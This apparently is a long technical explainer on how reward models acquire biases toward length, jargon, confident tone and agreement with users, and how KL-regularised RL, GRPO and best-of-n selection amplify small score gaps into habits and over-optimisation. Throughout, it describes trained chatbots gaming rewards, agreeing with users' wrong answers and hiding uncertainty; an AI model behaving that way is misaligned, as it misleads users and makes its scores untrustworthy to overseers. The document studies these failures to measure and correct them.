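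Reward models seem to have copied their preference for structure from people, while their preferences for length and jargon look more like shortcuts. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, labellers chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it, although the people in the experiment mostly rejected jargon when it was the only difference. This would be expected if answers with jargon in the training data also tended to be better informed. Alternatively, the rewritten answers may contain heavier jargon than real ones, or the participants in the experiment, who were from the United States and Britain, may have had different tastes from the original labellers.

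Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models by changing the data. They found comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and fine-tuned the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of the resulting pairs for each feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

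Miscalibration fell most for vagueness, by 22.7 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0), and jargon, by 17.0 points (2.9 to 31.1). It fell by 3.4 points for length, well within the margin of error, and rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, also within the margin of error. A rise for structure is not surprising, because the added pairs always put the feature in the losing answer. This teaches the reward model to penalise lists, even though people liked them. The repair shows that a modest number of comparisons can shift a preference for a style, which supports the idea that comparisons created the preference but does not prove it.

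### Broad instructions and obvious signs

An AI judge can acquire a preference without comparisons. A developer can tell it to reward playful answers, and it then has to identify them. Wit is hard to assess because it depends on the subject, the reader and the timing. A goblin in an explanation of batteries is much easier to detect. If the judge relies on such signs, it could score a dull explanation with a goblin above a witty one that has none.

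This is an inference, because none of the experiments described here gave a judge an instruction such as "be playful" and checked which words then scored higher. The Nerdy reward may have worked this way, but OpenAI has not said how it was computed.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem with a simple equation for the score J that a judge gives an answer y to a prompt x:

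J = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε

Here r_true is the true reward, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as favoring long or flattering answers, and ε is random noise. Training can raise the score by increasing B. In this equation, B depends only on the answer, not on the judge's instructions. The suspected preference for goblins would depend on the instructions, since a judge would give credit for a goblin only when asked about playfulness.

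A similar problem can occur in legal writing. *HARVE* (2026) lists ways an answer can earn a high score without being good, including adding Latin maxims that contribute nothing to the argument. Good legal writing does sometimes contain Latin, just as playful writing sometimes contains goblins. The list classifies these tactics but doesn't show how often judges scoring the answers reward needless Latin.

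Some evidence suggests that judges rely more on superficial features when the question they are asked is vague. Zhang and colleagues examined two sets of comparisons judged by GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 gave an overall preference, and the answers it preferred were on average 36% longer than the ones it rejected. In the other, it rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the preferred answers were only 13% longer, with weaker preferences for formatting too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the specific criteria explain the difference, although the two sets also contain different prompts and answers.

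Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges can differ sharply from people when asked only which answer is better. Three leading models of the time preferred the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. Agreement with the user is easier to spot than good advice, though the result doesn't show that this is why the judges preferred it.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write pairs of answers that differ only in whether they contain a creature metaphor, and have the same judge score them once for playfulness and once for clarity. If the judge scored the creature versions higher only for playfulness, the instruction would be responsible. If it scored them higher both times, it would have a general preference for them.

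### What current reward models prefer

Developers have known about reward models' length and formatting biases for years, and many have tried to remove them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this has worked in five public reward models. Four were recent and near the top of the rankings, and the fifth, based on DeBERTa, dates from 2023. Three of the recent models come from the same developer, Skywork, and share a training method.

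One test of length bias used school mathematics problems, where a correct answer stays correct however long it is. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A good reward model should choose each correct answer over the wrong one equally often.

| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer to wrong one | Prefers padded correct answer to wrong one | Loss of accuracy when correct answer is hedged | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
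|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, but it chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was padded. This is the traditional bias toward long answers. The four recent models had the opposite bias, and padding the correct answer made them more likely to choose the wrong one. It is reasonable to penalize padding, but not so heavily that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that the developers had selected to remove the old preference for long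 answers.

The way researchers test reward models may encourage the over-correction. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark, for superficial features that distinguish the better answer from the worse ones. In one of the benchmark's six parts, length and heavy formatting were strong signs of a rejected answer. A reward model that penalises long answers will do well on that part without assessing their content, so developers who choose models by their benchmark scores may be favouring models with this penalty.

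The recent models penalize length only in some settings. Across RewardBench 2 as a whole, their scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of that rise may be deserved, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. The larger problem of separating style from content also remains. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models score close to chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, which controls for style.

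All five reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer and left the wrong answer unhedged, the models chose the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The bias was even clearer when both answers were wrong. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer to the confident one in only 0.7% of cases. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would learn to sound confident even without good reason.

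The reward models also tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, even when the user was wrong. The test used only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward model should never prefer an answer that agrees with that suggestion, but the rate ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa. A recent or highly ranked model could still have a high rate, as AllenAI-Llama-8B did at 58%.

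Fein and colleagues also looked for a subtler preference for the way particular language models write. They took 4,800 answers by 24 models and calculated how probable each answer was according to ten language models. Common phrases are probable according to all ten, so they subtracted from each model's figure the median of the other nine. A high result means the answer sounds more like that model than the others. They then checked whether such answers got higher reward scores.

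The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in absolute terms, but some pairs of models had much higher ones. All five reward models favoured answers that sounded like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. A reward model did not necessarily favour the style of the model it was built on over other styles. Skywork-Qwen-8B is built on Qwen3-8B, but its correlation with that model's style was only 0.06, compared with 0.17 for the style of a Llama model.

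Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as contamination of the reward, but they did not hold the quality of the answers constant, and some of the ten models write better answers than others. The four recent reward models gave lower or roughly neutral scores to answers that sounded like Llama 2, which was an old and fairly weak model by then, so they may have been responding partly to quality. If the reward models prefer the style alone, however, training could give a new chatbot another model's habits of phrasing even though no labeller asked for them.

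### How a linear correction works

Fein and colleagues divide these biases into two groups, according to whether a simple change inside the reward model removes them. The change relies on how a reward model scores an answer. The layers before the last one turn the question and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and the last layer combines these into a single score. The list h can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, where features such as verbosity may correspond to directions.

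To find the direction for verbosity, the researchers collect h for many padded answers and many concise ones. They average each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. They then subtract from every h the part that lies along p:

h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

Here p · h measures how far the point lies in the direction p, and α sets how much of that to remove. The usual setting, α = 1, removes all of it, so the last layer can no longer use the direction p.

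Suppose, to simplify, that h had only two numbers, correctness and verbosity, and that the score was correctness minus half of verbosity. A concise correct answer at (2, 0) would score 2, and a concise wrong answer at (1, 0) would score 1. A padded correct answer at (2, 3) would score 0.5, below the wrong answer. Removing the verbosity number would give both correct answers 2 and leave the wrong one at 1.

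The correction worked well for length and uncertainty. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%, while their accuracy on concise answers hardly changed. Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was too small to be significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because its apparent skill with them had been entirely a preference for length. The average penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to nearly zero. A similar correction reduced a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list, but only in some models.

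Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the correction for length, so the side effects seem small. When Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, the correction slightly raised the share of correct picks, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same method failed for agreement with the user. Agreeing is right when the user is right, so the direction for agreement also carries useful information. On one set of questions, removing it from AllenAI-Llama-8B lowered the rate at which the model agreed with a user's mistake only from 55.4% to 52.4%. But when the model had been wrong and the user suggested the correct answer, the rate at which it accepted the suggestion fell from 78.0% to 19.6%. In other models, removing the direction reduced both kinds of agreement together.

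As a further check, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell biased from unbiased examples using h, removed the direction it relied on, and trained it again. They scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction contained almost all the information. For sycophancy, the classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, and it scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before any direction was removed. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, which explains why a correction cannot remove one and keep the other.

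Fein and colleagues place sensitivity to a model's writing style in the group that resists correction, but their evidence for this is weaker. The classifier's success with style started between 0.66 and 0.85 and fell to about 0.54 in four of the five reward models after they removed one direction, which is similar to the result for length. They also corrected the scores for agreement but report no attempt to do so for style. They argue that style is mixed up with content and varies from prompt to prompt, which is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

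A preference for goblins could belong to either group. Creature words are about as easy to identify as "I'm not entirely sure", so a developer could find a direction for them from pairs of answers with and without such words. But if the reward favoured playfulness in general, the correction could remove some of the playfulness that OpenAI wanted to reward, much as removing agreement made the reward models reject users who were right.

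## How training turns a small difference in score into a frequent habit

Juzek and Ward's participants chose texts with more of a chatbot's favourite words 52.4% of the time. A reward model with an equally slight preference for gremlins would look almost neutral on any single pair of answers, yet training on its scores could make gremlins many times more common. The size of the increase depends mainly on the uplift, δ, and the strength of the KL penalty, β. The uplift is the average difference in score between answers to the same prompt with and without a gremlin.

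### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

For any one prompt, a single policy maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

At the maximum, moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another must not raise the objective, so adding a small amount must change the objective equally whichever answer receives it. Differentiating the objective gives that change, per unit of probability, as r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1). Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(y) produces the exponential formula, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model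 researchers largely rediscovered what control theorists had worked out by 2007.

Now suppose that a gremlin adds δ to the score of any answer, and that gremlins are equally common in answers that are otherwise good and otherwise bad. Add up the formula over all answers with a gremlin, do the same for all answers without one, and divide. Z cancels, and so does the rest of the score, which leaves

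odds after training = odds before training · exp(δ/β)

where the odds are the probability of a gremlin divided by the probability of no gremlin.

Only the ratio δ/β matters. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it. A value of β therefore means little unless you know the scale of the rewards, and two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies.

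### From 1 answer in 1,000 to 1 in 8

Suppose the starting policy mentions a gremlin in 1 answer per 1,000, the uplift δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Then δ/β is 5, and training multiplies the odds of a mention by exp(5), or about 148. The odds rise from 1:999 to about 148:999, so 12.9% of answers mention a gremlin after training.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this change. Raising the frequency of gremlins from 0.1% to 12.9% gives a KL divergence of 0.129 · log(0.129/0.001) + 0.871 · log(0.871/0.999), or about 0.51 nats. At β = 0.1, this lowers the objective by 0.05 points, while the extra gremlins raise the average score by 0.06. Over a 300-token answer, the divergence averages less than 0.002 nats per token. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warned in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a very small but well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour with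 little KL divergence, and a verbal tic is a good example of such a change.

If one answer in 1,000 mentioned a gremlin at the start, mentioning one in every answer would add only log(1,000), or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the KL penalty penalizes a policy for giving answers that were unlikely at the start, but not for dropping answers that used to be common. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided that the starting policy already used them.

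For a reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry model, exp(δ) is the odds that a labeller prefers the answer with the gremlin. Training multiplies the odds of a gremlin by exp(δ) raised to the power 1/β. If labellers prefer the answer with the gremlin 52.4% of the time, the labeller's odds are 1.10 to 1, and the uplift δ is about 0.096. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.10 to the 20th power, or about 7. At β = 0.02, the exponent is 50 and the multiplier is about 120.

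| Answers with the feature before training | After, if δ = 0.096 and β = 0.05 | After, if δ = 0.096 and β = 0.02 | After, if δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 43.1% | 93.1% | 94.3% |

These penalties are not unusually weak. *ARMOR* treats values up to 0.1 as standard, and Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02 in one of their own training runs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as common. With that value, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy gives it more than 10^43 times the probability of the other. No real training run gets near that ratio, but the objective pushes the policy in that direction.

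GX-Chen and colleagues also calculate the value of β below which a rare answer with a higher score becomes more likely than a common one. For the gremlin with an uplift of 0.5, that value is 0.5/log(999), or about 0.072. Below it, most answers would mention a gremlin. In a small simulation, their formula predicted a switch between two answers at β = 0.132, and the policies they trained switched somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

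If two answers have equal scores, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged at any β. A score based only on whether a solution is correct should therefore not change how often gremlins appear, unless they are more common in correct solutions.

### Where the assumptions fail

A feature of style rarely changes the score by the same amount in every answer. Mentioning a gremlin, for example, might improve an answer about a phone battery but ruin one about a will. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, for any feature an answer either has or lacks, the ideal policy uses it more often exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among answers with the feature than among those without. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many slightly low ones.

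Suppose every plain answer scores 0, nine out of ten gremlin answers score −0.1, and the tenth scores 0.5. On average, a gremlin lowers the score by 0.04. At β = 1, training makes gremlins slightly rarer. At β = 0.1, it multiplies their odds by 15, because the one gremlin answer in ten that scores well far outweighs the other nine. A developer who checked only the average effect on the score would expect the habit to fade.

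Training also stops well before the optimum. Suppose that, apart from the gremlin's effect, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy for β = 0.1 is then about 50 nats from the starting policy, and nearly all of that distance comes from favoring other high-scoring qualities. If a run follows the same path but stops after 10 nats, an uplift of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a gremlin by about 9 instead of 148, and the tic appears in 0.9% of answers instead of 12.9%. The figures in the table are best read as the levels training is moving toward.

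The length of training can therefore matter as much as β. Gao and colleagues found in their 2022 experiments that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pull towards top-scoring outputs to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. In the paper's idealised model of learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly over training, so even a small, steady difference in reward eventually makes one outcome dominate.

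The formula also assumes that repetition doesn't lower an answer's score, which is realistic for a reward model that scores each answer separately. New comparisons could limit the habit if labellers grew tired of gremlins and began to reject them.

### Selecting the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, the number of answers, rather than β, determines how strongly a feature is amplified. If 1% of answers mention a gremlin and those answers always beat the others, the best of 16 will mention one with probability 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. The rate can rise at most n-fold in one round. But in rejection sampling, the model trains on the winners and may then go through another round. If it reproduced the winners' style exactly, a second round of best-of-16 would bring the rate to about 92%.

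An answer with a gremlin is certain to beat those without one only if the answers otherwise tie. If the rest of the score varies with a standard deviation of 1 and a gremlin adds 0.1, best-of-16 raises the gremlin's rate from 1% to only about 1.2%, because the winner is usually better in some other way. Shapira and colleagues give a general formula that depends on a score's rank among the answers the policy would give to that prompt, not on its size, so a small uplift has a large effect only if it moves answers past many competitors.

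### Scaling rewards within a group

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm from DeepSeek, compares several answers to the same prompt. It turns each score into an advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer:

advantage = (score − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the question about the phone. Seven get the same score, and the one with the gremlin gets 0.02 more. The group's average is 0.0025 above the common score, and its standard deviation is 0.0066. The gremlin answer gets an advantage of 0.0175/0.0066, or about 2.65, and the others get −0.38. If the gap were 2 points, the numerator and denominator would both be 100 times larger, so the advantage would still be 2.65. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that the advantage is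 the same for a gap of any size, but its figure is 2.47 because it uses the other common definition of the standard deviation.

Without the division, the gremlin's advantage would be 0.0175, about 150 times smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, for a one-point gap in groups of eight, leaving out the division shrinks the advantage only threefold. Some variants leave it out, including Dr. GRPO, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares with the original. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, so that small gaps in score still produce small advantages.

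The magnification matters most when answers score the same on everything else. If the other parts of the score vary by about a point within the group, a gap of 0.02 adds only about 0.02 to the advantage. But suppose a developer combines an automatic check of correctness with a weak reward for style. As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct answers, and the check gives all eight the same score. The style reward then determines the whole update from those groups, however little weight the developer gave it.

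Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies random noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the division makes updates disproportionately noisy for prompts whose answers get similar rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped it for this reason in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Much of the noise cancels out because it favours the gremlin in some groups and the plain answer in others, while a consistent preference pushes the same way every time.

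### Rare features and absent ones

Since training multiplies the starting odds, a feature whose probability is zero stays at zero. A language model gives nearly every phrase some tiny probability, but reinforcement learning can reward a phrase only if the model writes it during training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts. With eight answers to each, a phrase that occurs in one answer per million would have a 22% chance of appearing at all, while one that occurs in one answer per thousand should appear about 250 times.

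Rare rewards are also harder to learn from. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if a reward is zero unless a certain event happens, the signal-to-noise ratio in one rollout cannot exceed the square root of the event's probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 0.03, so the policy needs roughly 1,000 rollouts before the signal can match the noise.

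Among features that do appear, rare ones can grow the most in relative terms. In the last column of the table, a feature that starts at 0.1% becomes 129 times as common, while one that starts at 10% becomes less than ten times as common. In absolute terms, however, a rare feature grows slowly at first. When δ/β is small, a feature with rate p gains about p(1 − p) · δ/β, which is largest when half of all answers have it. A tic may therefore stay too rare for anyone to notice for much of training and then spread quickly.

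### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation has the same tendency because it comes from the same equation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the method takes the equation for the ideal policy, solves it for r, and uses the result in place of a reward model's score, without a constant that cancels when two answers are compared.

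If labellers choose the gremlin answer in 52.4% of otherwise equal pairs, the loss is lowest when β times the change in the log-odds of a gremlin equals 0.096. The odds therefore grow by a factor of exp(0.096/β), just as they would with a reward model. Here, though, the comparisons come from a fixed collection, so training can reinforce a phrase that the policy never writes by itself, as long as the preferred answers contain it.

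Rafailov and colleagues looked at length, which earlier work had shown this method to amplify. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries, then measured how well an answer's length predicted how much training had raised its probability. Length was a better predictor in the smaller models and in models that a strong penalty had kept close to the starting policy. The researchers suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or little room to change. If so, a strong penalty limits the total change but lets a superficial habit make up a larger share of it.

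### Amplification in trained models

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a direct measurement. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 points if it found a chosen feature: certain words (such as "empower"), a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a rigid format. They tested each of the four features on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, for a total of eight runs.

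The feature's frequency began to rise sharply in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 training steps. In five of these, it rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. It never took off in the other two runs, and the researchers suspect the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the policy to learn that it earned a bonus. The formula predicts growth even in those runs, but only for a policy that reaches the optimum.

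How quickly a feature spread depended on how it related to the rest of the score. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were only a little over half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and self-praise took the longest to spread, at 460 and 478 steps. The favoured words were about equally common in both kinds of answer and were spreading quickly by step 116. This agrees with the formula if we no longer assume that a feature is independent of the rest of the score, since a feature that tends to come with worse answers loses part of its bonus.

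In the experiment, a larger bonus sped up learning at first but hardly affected how fast the feature spread after taking off. The rigid format needed about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. In the formula, at β = 0.1, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 would change the multiplier on the odds from 20 to about 22,000. The researchers attribute the similar speeds to the difficulty of the format, which the model managed only 66% of the time when asked for it directly. Another possible explanation is that GRPO's scaling removes much of the bonus's size from each update. The formula predicts where training ends, not how fast it gets there, so these speeds don't test it.

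Shapira and colleagues tested whether agreeing with the user becomes more common when reward models score it higher, and less common when they score it lower. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-n selection to another model's answers. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the rest. Training can therefore strengthen a habit on some prompts and weaken it on others, which an average over all prompts may hide.

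The figures published for commercial chatbots are not enough to test whether the formula predicts the right size of effect. In Juzek and Ward's comparison of two versions of Llama, "underscore" became 29 times as frequent. The 52.4% preference corresponds to an uplift of 0.096, which would produce that increase at β = 0.03, a realistic value. But that preference came from texts that differed in many favoured words at once, so the uplift for "underscore" alone is unknown. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same formula to systematic shifts in raters' judgements and also concludes that the size of the effect in real systems has yet to be measured. Measuring it would require a developer to publish the uplift, the penalty, and the frequency of the feature before and after training. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes none of the three in full.

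## When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

OpenAI saw over-optimisation in an early project on summarising Reddit posts, where summaries got worse while their scores kept rising. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, then trained several policies against it with different KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written.

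Policies that stayed close to the starting model wrote better summaries than it did. As the penalty for moving away from that model weakened, the reward model predicted further gains, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This test used an earlier reward model, so its results don't describe the project's final system. The researchers also tried ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Selecting summaries by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a much lower quality, than selecting them by reward model.

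### Reward models in place of people

Tracing the whole rise and fall would take far more human judgements than researchers can usually collect. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true reward. It compared pairs of answers and always chose the one with the higher gold score. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these judgements. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

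One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" By the score of a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which got 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. The best of 100 was about a tornado and got 0.90 from the proxy but −0.34 from the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which got 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and it rated the pothole slightly above the sponge. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

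### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured the distance between the trained policy and the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. This measure suits best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers and has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If scores follow a bell curve, then for large n the best answer scores about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so the score grows roughly in proportion to d.

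The average gold score R, counted from the starting policy's average, followed one formula for each method:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it bend down sooner. Both coefficients depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at the very start of training, where its slope would be infinite.

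Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n selection, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1 and its height is β times that value of d.

| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
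| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Take α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 as illustrative values for best-of-n selection. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which is reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain at the peak is 1.0 standard deviation of the gold score. Choosing the best of 16 answers already gives a gain of 0.79, and choosing the best of 60,000 still gives 0.93. The gain would fall to zero only if a developer chose among about 200 billion answers.

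If α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.11 after about 55 nats, falls to 0.74 by 200 nats and is back at its starting level by about 400. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. The same number of nats therefore doesn't indicate the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

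### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a lower β, and for reinforcement learning α hardly depended on size. In the example above, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.14 moves the peak from 55 to 84 nats and raises its height from 1.11 to 1.28. A slightly better reward model can therefore allow much more training before the peak.

More comparisons also helped, though the improvement was less regular. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times did not.

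Recent work has studied the amount of data more closely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 answers. It grew in line with √(log M), as their theory had predicted. In their idealised model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

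σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit, and only more data can.

Adding data helps only a little. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, a curve based on log M fitted about as well as one based on the square root of log M. Aouad and colleagues did not use human preferences or train a policy, so the law remains untested under the conditions in which developers would use it.

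The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy's errors any sooner. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites this comparison as evidence that policy size matters little, though two sizes are weak evidence for that claim.

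Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, as ending training early would. The researchers warn that other training settings could change this result.

### Why noise alone cannot make answers worse

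Suppose that a proxy score is the true reward X plus random noise Z that has nothing to do with quality. The answers with the highest scores will then tend to be good answers that also had lucky noise, so they will be less good than their scores suggest. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. If X and Z are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected true reward of an answer with proxy score s is

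E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If both averages are zero and the noise varies as much as the true reward, the fraction at the end is one half. An answer with a score of 2 then has an expected true reward of 1, and an answer with a score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. More noise makes the fraction smaller, but it stays above zero, so a higher score always means a better answer on average. Noise of this kind can waste much of the optimisation, but it cannot produce a falling curve.

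The gold scores did fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or something else caused the drop. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which a relation that holds for ordinary answers fails for extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths that labellers saw, but the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond it. Similarly, a gremlin might be a sign of lively writing in ordinary explanations, but few labellers are likely to have judged an explanation with a gremlin in every sentence. This explanation of the curves is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

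A reward model's average accuracy can be a poor guide to the result of training against it. Optimisation moves the policy towards the answers that score highest, so mistakes about mediocre answers soon stop mattering. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues on these grounds that the reward model's accuracy among the best answers determines the result.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

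Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same rise and fall occurs. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes with this method and two variants of it, at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries, and the models' win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

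The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, started to decline almost immediately, while the one with 6.9 billion held up better. This is consistent with the result on policy size, because in direct methods the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models hold up better too. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

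Part of the explanation is that the loss doesn't determine how much total probability the judged answers keep. Suppose the data contain two contradictory verdicts on the same pair of answers, one favoring each. The loss is lowest when training leaves the ratio of the two answers' probabilities unchanged, whether together they keep nearly all of the probability or almost none. The rest can go to a third answer that nobody has judged. In small simulations, all three methods moved probability to such answers.

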